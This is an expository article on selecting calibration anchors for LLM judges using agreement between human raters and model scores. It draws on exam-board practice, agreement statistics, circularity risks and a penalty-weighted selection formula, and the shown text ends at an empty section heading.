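# Selecting calibration anchors by agreement between human raters and LLM judges, and the risk of circularity

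## What calibration anchors are and how LLM judges use them

A calibration anchor is a reference item with a trusted score. Evaluators use it to set or check the scale on which a grader marks other items. Exam boards trained human markers with such items long before language models existed. Now the grader is often a language model, and it can also help pick the anchors used to check its own scale, a problem exam boards did not have in this form.

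An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a human rater. These outputs, such as summaries or chatbot replies, mostly come from other language models. The judge receives a prompt with the task, the answer and a scoring guide (a rubric), and writes a reply that contains a verdict. The verdict is either a grade for one answer, such as 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 (pointwise judging), or a preference between two answers (pairwise judging). In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), a program took the last integer in each reply as the score. Because models generate text partly at random, the same answer can get a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. The size of this variation is called the judge spread.

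A raw score of this kind is not tied to the human scale. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) reports that some judges score consistently above or below human raters, by an amount that varies by model. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), human and judge scores put the evaluation metrics in mostly the same order but differed in level. Scores from a new judge are also not comparable with those from the judge it replaces. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) provides a fixed set of 32 anchors to address this problem. For example, if a company replaces its judge and its chatbot's average score rises from 3.6 to 4.1, either the chatbot has improved or the new judge scores more generously. If the new judge also scores a set of unchanged anchors half a point higher than the old one did, more generous scoring is the more likely explanation.

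### Anchor papers in the national assessment

The practice comes from large-scale essay marking, where many people must apply one scale to answers they can't mark with an answer key. A well-documented case is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) runs to assess US school students. According to NCES, 128 scorers marked just over two million written answers in mathematics alone in 2022.

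According to NCES, staff select anchor papers, practice sets and qualifying sets from 200 sample responses to each question, and a committee of educators and subject experts reviews the samples before scoring begins. Scorers then train on one question at a time. In the procedure described in NCES's *Training Packets*, the trainer reads aloud the question and the description of each score level, then takes the group through the anchor papers. NCES requires notes on the training papers that explain each score. Scorers then independently mark one or two practice sets of 10 to 12 papers, and the trainer gives the correct scores afterwards and discusses them.

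For the harder questions, NCES's *Qualifying Sets* also requires scorers to pass a test. They mark two further sets of 10 to 12 papers that experts have already scored, and must match the experts' scores exactly on 90% of papers where the question has two score levels, 80% where it has three, and 70% where it has four or more. The test uses different papers from those used to teach the scale. A scorer who has just spent ten minutes discussing a paper will probably mark it correctly, whether or not they can score a new one.

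Checks continue after live scoring begins. According to NCES's *Calibration of Scoring Raters*, a team generally prevents drift by marking a set of responses that already have correct scores, usually five to ten, after any break of more than fifteen minutes. These sets may reuse training papers, which does less harm here because the sets are partly meant as reminders. NCES's *NAEP Item Scoring Process* also describes trend scoring across years, in which scorers mark papers from earlier assessments and must reproduce the earlier standard before they start on new ones.

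### Three uses with LLM judges

Evaluators use anchors with LLM judges in three ways, and each has a counterpart in NAEP.

A scored example in the prompt is the closest equivalent to the anchor paper. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), human raters scored 36 chatbot replies and wrote short reasons for their scores. For each new reply, a program retrieved three of the 36, matched on the chatbot's persona, the topic and the stage of the conversation, and showed them to the judge with all five human ratings. Examples used this way must illustrate their scores clearly and resemble the answers the judge will score. Because only a few fit in a prompt, each one matters a lot, and the rules for choosing them are a separate subject.

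How much such examples help is uncertain. Lail and Markham tested them on RewardBench 2, where the judge must give the best of four answers the highest score. One scored example raised accuracy by one to two percentage points over a baseline of 71.7%. Accuracy was slightly higher when the example was a poor answer (73.8%) than when it was a good one (72.4%). Averaging eight runs of the judge brought accuracy to 81.5% without any example, and adding one changed almost nothing. These results are limited evidence about anchors because the example's score came from a language model, so it was not a trusted score in the sense used here. Picking the best of four answers also depends on the order of the scores, whereas an anchor is there chiefly to fix their level.

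The second use is to fit a score map, a function that converts a judge's raw scores to the human scale. Evaluators fit the map to items that have both a human and a judge score, and it may be as simple as subtracting half a point. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, match quantiles. If 30% of the anchors have a judge score of 3 or lower, and 30% have a human score of 2 or lower, the judge's 3 becomes a 2. They compared 17 methods of fitting a map, with four judges and five datasets, and measured the error on the 30% of items held out from fitting. Fourteen of the 17 improved significantly on the raw scores, but the median correlation between the judge's and humans' rankings of the items was 0.494 both before and after. A map that never decreases cannot lift a low-scored item above a high-scored one, so it can correct a judge that is too generous but not one that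 gives worse answers higher scores.

A map needs many anchors. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that the 95% interval for the benefit of a straight-line map included zero with fewer than about 40 anchors. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a simple linear correction did better overall than a flexible neural one with 100 anchors, but the neural one did better on every measure with 1,500. The anchors also need to span the scale and show the human–judge gap (the judge's mean score for an item minus the human mean score) at its usual size, because the map is fitted to that gap. The human scores must also be stable. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* had two rounds of human scoring, and on some metrics a correction fitted to the first round would have changed if fitted to the second.

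Finally, evaluators can re-score fixed items from time to time to detect drift. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) notes that the models behind hosted services change, sometimes without notice, so a judge may shift while its name stays the same. Exam boards have long worried about drift in human raters. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) describes the usual check, in which new raters score a sample of old papers and analysts measure exact agreement between the old and new scores or compare their means.

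An anchor used to detect shifts in a judge's scoring must stay unchanged and out of the prompt, and the judge's scores for it should vary little between runs. Suppose the judge's score for each item varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean of 25 such items then has a standard error of 0.1, and the difference between the means on two occasions has a standard error of about 0.14. A shift of less than roughly 0.3 points would be hard to tell from noise. A shift can be detected without human scores, but they are needed to decide whether it went in the right direction.

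### Two other meanings of "anchor"

In pairwise benchmarks, an anchor is a model rather than an item. Comparing 22 models with each other on 750 prompts takes 173,250 comparisons, so popular benchmarks compare every model with a single one instead. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 22 models as the anchor and compared the resulting ranking with the one from all pairs. Anchors from the middle of the ranking gave the closest match. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.957 when Gemma 3 27B was the anchor and 0.818 when it was o3, the strongest model of the set. o3 was a worse anchor because it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which all the others lose gives no information about how they rank against each other. The middle depends on which models are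 being compared, so a stronger set of models needs a stronger anchor.

Anchoring bias is the tendency for a number already seen to pull later estimates toward it. A scored example in the prompt presumably works as a calibration anchor through this same bias. Lail and Markham cite the bias as their reason for trying a scored example, and they found that one from a different subject category helped as much as a good answer from the same category. A wrong score in the prompt might shift the judge's scores just as much.

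### Measures of agreement

Whether an item suits any of these uses, and whether the judge is good, depends on how one measures agreement. Four measures appear often in the literature.

Percent agreement, or exact match, is the share of items to which two raters give the same score. It is easy to interpret, but it falls as the number of score levels rises. NCES expects close to 100% on a simple two-level mathematics question and accepts 60% on a six-level essay. In 2007, NCES recorded 57% to 68% agreement between trained scorers on eight grade 8 essay questions.

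Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that guessing would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned scores at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Its basic form treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as just as serious as one between 1 and 5.

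Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It allows more than two raters and can weight each disagreement by its size, for instance by the squared difference between the scores.

Rank correlation measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the items. Spearman's version correlates the ranks. Kendall's compares the number of item pairs the raters put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. Neither depends on how high or low the scores are overall.

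The invented scores below, for ten items on a five-point scale, pull the measures apart. Alpha uses squared differences.

| | Items 1–7 | Item 8 | Item 9 | Item 10 | Percent agreement | Kappa | Alpha | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 4 each | 4 | 3 | 2 | | | | |
| Judge A | 5 each | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0% | −0.10 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Judge B | 4 each | 3 | 4 | 4 | 70% | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.17 |

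Judge A scores every item one point higher than the human raters do, so it never matches them. But it ranks the items perfectly, and subtracting one point would make every score match. Judge B matches the human score on seven of the ten items, but it misses both weak answers and marks down a good one. Its agreement reaches 70% because nearly every item is a 4. The human raters give a 4 to 80% of items and Judge B to 90%, and each gives a single 3, so chance alone would yield 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73% agreement. Selecting by percent agreement would keep Judge B, even though Judge A is the better judge.

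Real judges also show such a gap. Norman and colleagues ran 21 models from nine providers as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of pairwise comparisons with expert human verdicts, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points for every model. The model with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51. The average gap was smaller on JudgeBench (about 24 points) and RewardBench (about 10).

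Chance agreement explains only part of the MT-Bench gap between 85% raw agreement and a kappa of about 0.48, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement at about one third. At that level, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, and a kappa of 0.48 would correspond to only 65% raw agreement. They probably get the higher figure because they exclude items that the human raters called a tie when computing raw agreement, but apparently include them when computing kappa. If so, about 20 of the 37 points come from ties and 17 from chance. An "85% agreement" figure still means little unless one knows which items it covers and how much agreement guessing would produce.

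The same study gives a reason not to treat a small judge spread as a sign of quality. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability (agreement with itself on repeated runs) of 0.992, the highest of the models tested for reliability. But it also had the strongest position bias (a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt) of all 21 models.

### Which item does which job

Evaluators can put a human-rated item in the pool from which they choose anchors, fit a score map on it, or keep it in a test set used only to measure the judge. Because human ratings are expensive, it is tempting to use the same item for all three purposes.

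An item used for either of the first two jobs is unsuitable for the third. A flexible enough map from judge scores to human scores can reproduce the human score of every anchor whose judge score is unique, so its error on the anchors may be close to zero even if the judge is poor on other items. Selection has a similar effect without any fitting. If we start with 200 human-rated items and keep the 50 on which the judge and humans agree most closely, the judge will show excellent agreement on those 50. This would happen even if the judge had scored all 200 at random, because with that many items some random scores fall close to the human ones.

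Subasic and colleagues avoid the first problem with their held-out 30%, and *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* checked its judge on human-rated replies outside the bank of 36. This separation matters even more when anchors are chosen by human–judge agreement, because the judge's own scores then determine which items are included. Using those items to correct or test the same judge is circular.

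## Which items make good anchors

Once an item has several human ratings and several judge scores, three numbers describe it: the human spread (the standard deviation of the human ratings), the judge spread (the standard deviation of the judge's scores over repeated runs) and the human–judge gap. Selecting anchors by agreement means preferring items for which all three are close to zero. In practice, a selection score adds them up with penalty weights. But keeping each number small protects against a different problem, and the argument for a small human spread is much stronger than the argument for a small gap.

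### Criteria for a single item

If human raters differ little on an item, its trusted score would probably change little with different raters. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, though, the mean of four ratings has a standard error of 0.5, and two panels of four would differ by half a point or more about half the time. Such an item can't anchor a scale because its score depends too much on who rated it.

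The same test applies to whole metrics. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had three people score 242 conversations between customers and automated telecom or retail agents. They measured disagreement on each metric by dividing the range of the three annotators' average scores by the mean. Disagreement was 0.11 for the accuracy of critical fields, 0.14 for turn efficiency, and 0.15 for both confirmation recall and user experience, and they consider these four metrics stable enough to calibrate a judge to. It was higher for confirmation precision (0.27), the number of turns the agent took to recover from an error (0.46), and reaching the goal after a speech-recognition error (0.77). In one batch of telecom conversations, the three annotators counted an average of 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 recovery turns. Raters need a clearer definition of recovery before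 anyone fits a correction to such counts. These figures compare averages over about 40 conversations, so the annotators probably agree less on single conversations.

The judge spread matters because it makes the gap harder to measure. If a judge's scores for an item vary with a standard deviation of 0.8, a single run can easily show a gap of one point when the average gap is zero. Averaging over more runs fixes this and costs far less than collecting more human ratings. The judge spread is a weak guide to whether the judge is right. Lail and Markham found a correlation of −0.13 between the variance of repeated scores and correctness. Given one question that the judge got wrong and one that it got right, the variance was higher for the wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

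A small spread in judge scores can also come from the model's settings. Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, used GPT-4o to score what surgeons say to trainees during operations, on six criteria such as clarity and urgency. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, to zero. Two runs agreed almost perfectly, with a weighted kappa (which counts large disagreements more heavily) between 0.92 and 1.00. On timeliness, kappa was 0.94 between the two runs but only 0.44 between two human raters. A filter on judge spread would have passed nearly every item, including those on which the humans disagreed.

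A large gap between human and LLM ratings can reveal a mistake in the data. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* describes a set of 21,610 pairwise comparisons on which three human raters agreed fairly well with one another (kappa about 0.54), but GPT-4's verdicts had a kappa of about −0.19 with each of them. Guessing would give a kappa near zero, so the most likely explanation is that the labels A and B were swapped, and the paper excludes the set from its analysis. A gap of two or three points on a single item is also a good reason to check for a mistyped score or a truncated answer.

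If that check finds nothing, the gap comes from the judge. For example, if a judge scores long-winded answers one point too high, all of them will do badly on the gap criterion, even though their human scores may be sound.

### Items that the three numbers misjudge

The invented ratings below, on a five-point scale, show how little the three numbers can tell apart.

| Item | Human ratings | Judge's scores | Human spread | Judge spread | Gap |
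|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer, sound score | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty reply | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fluent answer with an unnoticed error | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer with only two ratings | 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer that divides the raters | 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer that the judge overrates | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | +2 |

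An empty reply has almost no value as an anchor, because everyone gives it a 1 and it can't help a judge tell a 3 from a 4. Selecting items for low human spread nevertheless favours items of this kind, partly because raters have little room to differ near the ends of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, an item with mean m cannot have a variance above (m − 1)(5 − m), so the largest possible standard deviation is 2 for an item with a mean of 3, but only 0.87 for one with a mean of 1.2. An evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing spreads only among items at the same score level. One or two trivial items are still worth keeping, since they can reveal a serious fault, such as a judge giving an empty reply a 3.

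The answer that divides the raters shows why equal means are not enough. The judge consistently gives it a 3, which matches the human mean, but only one of the five people gave it a 3. If a prompt used this item as an example of a 3, it would illustrate a score that most of the raters didn't give. A rule that looks only at the gap between the judge's score and the human mean would rank it first. The spread of the human ratings reveals the problem, provided that the evaluator has kept the individual ratings and not just their average.

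Measuring agreement doesn't reveal errors that all the raters miss. For example, an answer about a medicine might give the wrong dose in confident, well-organised prose. Raters who don't look up the dose will give the answer a 5, and adding more raters who don't check will only make that score look more secure, so somebody has to look up the dose. Milder versions of this problem are probably common. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), a study of essay scoring by 22 language models, cites earlier findings that human scores correlate with essay length and that LLM judges favour long answers. If people and LLM judges both reward padding, padded essays will look like excellent anchors.

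If an item has only two ratings, they may agree by chance. Suppose half of all qualified raters would give an answer a 2 and the other half a 4. A filter for zero spread among human ratings would pass about half of such answers if each had two ratings from randomly picked raters, but only about one in 16 if each had five. So evaluators should require a minimum number of ratings before applying any threshold on the spread. If money is short, they can collect two ratings for every item and then pay for new ones only on the items that pass the filter.

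The item in the last row of the table is an awkward case. Five people agree on a 2, so the human score is as reliable as such scores get, and the item is rejected as an anchor only because the LLM judge scores it incorrectly.

### Criteria for the whole set

Fifty sound items can still make a poor set if their human scores all lie between 3 and 4. A score map then has to extrapolate to the rest of the scale, and examples in a prompt don't show the judge what a 1 looks like. This matters particularly for judges that compress grades toward the middle, which *Close in Order, Off in Scale* lists among the known biases of LLM essay scoring. Such a judge scores bad essays too high, good ones too low, and middling ones about right. Selecting items with a small gap between human and judge scores would therefore fill the set with middling essays and remove the ones that reveal the bias. Selecting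 items on which human raters agree closely favors the ends of the scale instead. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out, so evaluators need to check coverage separately at each score level.

The anchor set also has to cover the kinds of content the judge will score. A judge may score ordinary answers well but misjudge refusals, very short replies or answers in a second language. If the anchors include none of these, a score map or prompt built from them won't help with such cases, and the evaluator will have no warning that the scores may be wrong.

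The number of anchors needed depends on their use. A prompt may have room for only two or three. When anchors are used to estimate a constant correction, the error shrinks with the square root of their number. If the gap between human and LLM scores has a standard deviation of 1 point across items, the mean gap has a standard error of 0.32 with 10 anchors and 0.16 with 40. Covering every level requires more anchors, since ten at each of five levels is already 50.

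Exam boards reached similar criteria for human markers. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021) sets out the guidance of the US testing organisation ETS (Educational Testing Service). ETS asks that exemplars, its word for anchor papers and similar samples, cover every score level and the different styles of response within each level. Written exemplars should vary in grammar, vocabulary and length, and spoken ones in accent and speed. As far as possible, exemplars should also reflect the test takers' native languages and cultural backgrounds. ETS wants them chosen from as large a pool of responses as possible, because a small pool rarely contains this variety.

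ETS also wants exemplars of responses that are hard to score, such as off-topic or unscorable ones, so that raters learn how to mark them or when to pass them to an expert. Selecting only items on which human scores vary little would tend to discard these responses. They make good anchors because experts have decided how to treat them, even if untrained raters would disagree.

McCaffrey and colleagues say that the score on an exemplar must be a true consensus of several content experts, meaning test developers or senior scoring staff with a record of accurate marking. They warn that an exemplar without a clear consensus score may cause errors in live scoring, and they ask testing programmes to record who sat on the panel. Consensus in this sense is different from a small standard deviation. Experts who first gave a paper a 2 and a 4 can discuss it, find that one of them missed a step in the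 argument, and settle on a score with a written reason. Five people who rate independently and all miss the same step can give the same wrong score, with a standard deviation of zero.

Human raters who train on an exemplar do not help set its score. An LLM judge is in the same position as those raters, so choosing anchors because the judge's scores are close to the human scores is like training new staff on papers they already mark correctly.

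The choice of anchors can change ratings even when the rubric stays the same. *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009) compared ratings of the same writing samples made with anchor papers from one school grade and with anchor papers from three. The analysis used Rasch models, which estimate the quality of a text separately from the severity of the rater. The ratings differed between the conditions in both level and rank order. The study presumes that the anchor papers caused this, but a different group of raters worked in each condition, and the groups might have differed in other ways. If the presumption is right, the change in rank order is more serious than the change in level. Subtracting a constant can correct a shift in level, but a change in rank order probably means that the raters have begun to reward different qualities.

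### What anchors do for LLM judges

The most direct evidence comes from essay scoring. *Anchor Is the Key* tested prompts for scoring argumentative essays by secondary school students, adding the rubric, the source texts and anchor papers. Anchor papers significantly improved agreement between model and human scores, bringing it closer to the agreement between two humans. GPT-4o performed best, and the cheaper GPT-4o mini came close. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* cites two other studies in which example essays substantially improved agreement, and notes that more detailed rubrics often do not, which is a reason to prefer anchors to longer instructions.

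An LLM judge can agree better with human raters by matching the overall level of their marks, by ranking the items more as they do, or both. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) measures the two separately. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked 55 physics essays. Without examples, they marked lower than the human markers, whether or not they had the mark scheme. With the mark scheme and scored exemplars, their marks moved much closer to the human distribution. But the rank correlation with the human marks stayed between −0.02 and 0.11, and the 95% interval included zero for every model.

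The experiment shows that a judge's average error can fall substantially while its ranking of the essays still agrees with these human markers' rankings no better than chance. It does not prove that anchors never improve the ranking, because the markers' rankings were extremely unreliable, and no judge can match an order that the markers don't share.

Lail and Markham's scored-example experiment, which raised accuracy by one to two percentage points, measured only whether the judge ranked answers in the right order. For each of 1,753 questions, they picked another question at random, scored one of its answers once with the judge's own model, and put the answer and its score into the prompt. The margin of error on the baseline was about two points, so the small differences between good, bad and off-category examples mean little. A fourth version, which showed one good and one bad answer, did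 about as well. A single sentence telling the judge what to look for in each category raised accuracy by 3.0 points, more than any of the examples did.

Two details of the experiment limit what we can conclude about anchors. Without an example, 20.4% of the questions ended in a tie for the top score, and ties counted as errors. Averaging eight runs cut the ties to 4.5%, so part of the large gain from averaging came from breaking ties. The example's score was also the judge's own, so the anchor met the gap criterion almost by definition.

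*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, which found score maps unreliable below about 40 anchors, also tested including human-rated examples in the prompt. It used 405 answers to medical questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, with human scores for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. For two fine-tuned judges, it fitted a straight-line map for each of these four rubrics on some of the answers, then correlated the mapped scores with the human scores on the rest.

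| Anchors used for the map | Correlation, Sarvam-M | Correlation, Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 0.136 | 0.154 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 40 | 0.112 | 0.109 |
| 80 | 0.131 | 0.132 |
| 160 | 0.144 | 0.150 |

With 10 anchors, the map cut the correlation by more than half. No judge did better with a map than without one until there were 160 anchors, and then only one did slightly better. A rising straight line can't change a correlation within one rubric, so the harm must come from small samples that give the line the wrong slope, sometimes even a falling one, and from shifts between the four rubrics, which the analysis pools. The experiment therefore shows how badly a map can go wrong on few anchors, but it doesn't measure how well a map corrects the level, which is its main purpose.

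Putting examples in the prompt worked better. With up to three human-rated examples for each language and rubric, the correlation rose from 0.106 to 0.184 for the original Sarvam-M, from 0.124 to 0.166 for Gemma 3, and only from 0.011 to 0.019 for Aya Expanse. A fine-tuned Sarvam-M with three examples also reached 0.184, and unlike the original it improved on all four rubrics. All of these judges remain poor, since a correlation of 0.184 accounts for about 3% of the variance in the human scores. For the original models, the examples came from a pool separate from the test questions. The selection rule took the shortest examples first and rotated through the score levels, without considering whether the judge agreed with the human ratings.

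### Agreement among judges is not agreement with people

The main finding of *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* is a warning against choosing anchors by having several models score the pool and keeping the items on which they agree. This method is appealing because human ratings are scarce and judge scores are easy to get. In that study, five models and three people scored the same 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two individual scorers of each kind.

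| Rubric | Two people | Two LLMs | An LLM and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

On task quality, which has a checkable answer, models agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. On the other two rubrics, the models agreed with each other about as much as the people did, but agreement between models and people was only 58% and 66% of that level. Judged only by their agreement with each other, the models would have seemed as reliable as the human panel. The gap was wider when judges chose between two medical answers, with a kappa of 0.445 between models and 0.128 between models and humans.

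The paper represents each scorer's marks as a direction in space, and the cosine of the angle between two scorers is the size of their correlation. For linguistic acceptability, the angles imply a correlation with the mean of two human raters of about 0.25 for a single LLM judge and about 0.38 for five judges averaged together. The gains shrank steadily as judges were added, and extrapolating them gives a limit of about 0.40 for any number of judges of this kind. A single human rater reached 0.43 against the same target. Averaging cancels errors that differ from model to model, but not errors the models share. The limit is extrapolated from only five models, but the results indicate that the judges share a way of scoring and that averaging moves the combined scores toward it.

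Choosing models from different companies may not solve the problem. Among the 14 untrained models that judged the medical answers, the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and Qwen3-Next and GPT-4o were the closest. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) also found that models scoring graduate students' English writing agreed with each other more than with human assessors in virtually all cases. For the use of connectors, the models' scores were consistently more than a point away from the human scores.

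For anchor selection, five agreeing LLM judges therefore provide much less evidence than five independent opinions. Relying on their agreement also skews the content of the anchor set. In the medical material, the models scored whether the information was complete, while the human raters also cared whether a patient could afford the treatment and whether the answer was reassuring. A rule that keeps only items on which all the models and humans agree would tend to drop answers whose human score depended on cost or tone. The remaining anchors would have high agreement but leave out part of what people value.

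The human ratings alone give a better early warning of unreliable judge scores. Across nine combinations of rubric and subject, the models were further from the humans where the humans agreed less with each other (a rank correlation of −0.78 between human agreement and the angle between models and humans). The sample is small, and three of the nine points come from the one checkable rubric. Still, an evaluator can compute human agreement before running any judge and use it to identify where judge scores deserve the least trust.

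### Items on which people overrule the judge

The opposite rule is to choose items that the judge gets wrong, because correcting those errors should improve it more. Kocielnik and colleagues used this rule for their surgical judge. For each of the six criteria, they first took two remarks that GPT-4o had scored high, one it had scored in the middle and two it had scored low, 30 in all. Two people with surgical knowledge scored these independently, without seeing the model's scores. When both gave the same score and it differed from the model's, the researchers added the remark to the rubric as a new example, with at most two for each described score level.

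The researchers then measured agreement on 30 other remarks. The weighted kappa between the model and the average of the two humans ranged from 0.54 for timeliness to 0.79 for actionability. On four of the six criteria, it was higher than the kappa between the two humans. This comparison favors the model because the average of two raters is less noisy than a single rater's scores. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, for example, the models' correlation with the humans on task quality was 0.418 against individual raters and 0.519 against the mean of three. With 30 remarks, the intervals are also wide, such as 0.42 to 0.86 for encouragement.

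The study shows that a judge can reach substantial agreement with people on new items after disputed examples are added to its rubric. The larger difficulty is that we don't know how much those examples contributed, because the study reports no comparison with a rubric that lacked them, or with one that had examples on which the model and humans agreed.

Singh and colleagues conclude that steady human scores with a large gap between human and judge scores suit calibration well. Their largest gaps were on two safety metrics, where human scores in the telecom conversations averaged 0.99 and 0.86 and both judges scored about 0.2. The annotators' relative ranges on these metrics were fairly small, at 0.15 and 0.20. They trace much of the gap to cases such as a locked SIM card, where the agent should hand the customer to a human. The judges sometimes credited the handover and sometimes penalised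 the agent for leaving the task unfinished. A scored example of a necessary handover, with the reason written out, addresses this inconsistency directly, but a rule that selects only items with small gaps would exclude it.

The physics essays support the same conclusion. The models marked too low before they saw exemplars, so a typical script had a large gap between the human and model marks. Keeping only scripts with a small gap would have left the unusual ones that the models happened to mark correctly, and these would have shown the models much less about how far to raise their marks.

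Disputed items are risky anchors because the judge may be right. Human errors also produce large gaps between human and judge scores, so selecting items with large gaps picks up those errors. Two matching human ratings give little protection, for the reasons given above, and a wrong score in the prompt could do lasting damage because it affects every later judgement. Selecting disputed items favours unusual ones, so a prompt with room for three examples could end up with three special cases and no ordinary one. Items on which everyone agrees better show what an ordinary 3 looks like, and they make good fixed items for detecting drift if the judge spread is small.

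On balance, the evidence favours choosing anchors first by human consensus and coverage, then using the gap between human and judge scores to decide which items experts should re-examine. If the experts confirm the human score, the item is a strong candidate for the prompt. A score map should be fitted to gaps of ordinary size, so a sample spread evenly over the score levels will do better than one picked for agreement or dispute. No study cited here has compared agreed and disputed items on the same judge, so the case for using disputed items in prompts rests more on reasoning than on measured gains.

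Anchors chosen by the gap between human and judge ratings, in either direction, are also specific to one judge. When Kocielnik and colleagues gave their finished rubric to two other models, the average weighted kappa with GPT-4o was only 0.53 for Mistral Small 3.2 and 0.60 for Qwen3-Next. Examples that correct GPT-4o's mistakes may therefore not help its successor. When the model changes, the evaluator has to measure every gap again, but the human ratings and the set's coverage stay the same.

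## Penalty terms that balance human and judge scores

To rank candidate anchors, an evaluator has to turn the human spread, the judge spread and the human–judge gap into one number per item. A general way to do this is

selection score = human variance + μ × judge variance + λ × (human–judge gap)²

where a lower score is better. The penalty weights μ and λ set how heavily judge variance and the gap count against an item, relative to human variance, which always has a weight of 1.

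This formula is a reconstruction. There appears to be no standard formula for choosing anchors, and the published rules discussed below contain only some of these terms. Writing all the terms in one line makes it easier to see what each rule leaves out.

When both weights are zero, the judge has no influence on the choice, so the same anchors serve any judge. Raising μ penalises items that the judge scores inconsistently. It can usually stay small because extra runs of the judge cost little, but items for detecting drift need steady scores, which justifies a higher value. Raising λ penalises items that the judge scores differently from people. When λ is very large, human variance hardly matters, and an item can be selected even if raters disagree on it, because their average happens to match the judge's. A negative λ would favour items that the judge gets wrong. Kocielnik and colleagues applied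 a strict version of that idea when they added remarks to their rubric only if both humans agreed with each other and not with the model.

### A worked example

The invented items below are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Item | Human mean (SD) | Judge mean (SD) | Score, λ = μ = 0 | Score, λ = μ = 1 | Score, μ = 1, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 (0.2) | 4.1 (0.1) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.05 |
| B | 2.0 (0.2) | 3.2 (0.1) | 0.04 | 1.49 | 144.05 |
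| C | 3.0 (1.0) | 3.0 (0.1) | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| D | 1.2 (0.3) | 1.3 (0.8) | 0.09 | 0.74 | 1.73 |

With both weights at zero, A and B tie for first place because people agree equally well on them. Raising both weights to 1 gives B a score of 0.04 + 0.01 + 1.2² = 1.49 and drops it to last place, below C. People disagree far more on C, and B's only problem is that the judge scores it too high.

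An evaluator choosing two anchors would pick A and B without the penalties, and A and D with them. The penalties reduce the average gap on the chosen pair from 0.65 to 0.10 points, but the judge still inflates scores as much as before, so a correction fitted to A and D would miss most of the judge's error on items like B. Neither pair is typical, since the average gap across all four items is 0.35.

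Small changes in the weights can change the ranking. With μ = 1, B falls behind D when λ passes 0.48 and behind C when λ passes 0.67. With μ = 0, the judge's unsteady scores for D no longer count, and B falls behind D with a λ of only 0.035. C takes first place once λ exceeds 96. An evaluator should therefore rank the pool at several weights and closely examine the items whose rank changes.

### Common units

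The gap is meaningful only if people and the judge use the same scale. In the conversation data described below, people score from 0 to 1 and the judges score from 0 to 10. A human score of 0.7 and a judge score of 7 are roughly equivalent, but their difference is 6.3, and its square would far outweigh the other terms.

The simplest conversion lines up the ends of the two scales. A judge score j between 0 and 10 becomes 1 + 0.4j on a scale from 1 to 5. The conversion multiplies standard deviations by 0.4 and variances by 0.16, so a judge mean of 7 with a standard deviation of 0.5 becomes 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

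Another option is to standardise each set of scores by shifting and rescaling it to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the pool. Suppose a judge scores nearly everything one point too high. If the evaluator only converts the scores to a common scale, a typical item has a gap of +1, and the gap term favours unusual items that the judge scores less generously. After standardising, the gap term penalises only departures from the judge's usual behaviour. That suits anchors for a score map, which will remove a constant offset anyway. But standardising is itself a score map fitted to the pool's human scores, so none of those items can later be used as a fresh test.

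### Penalties, cut-offs and published rules

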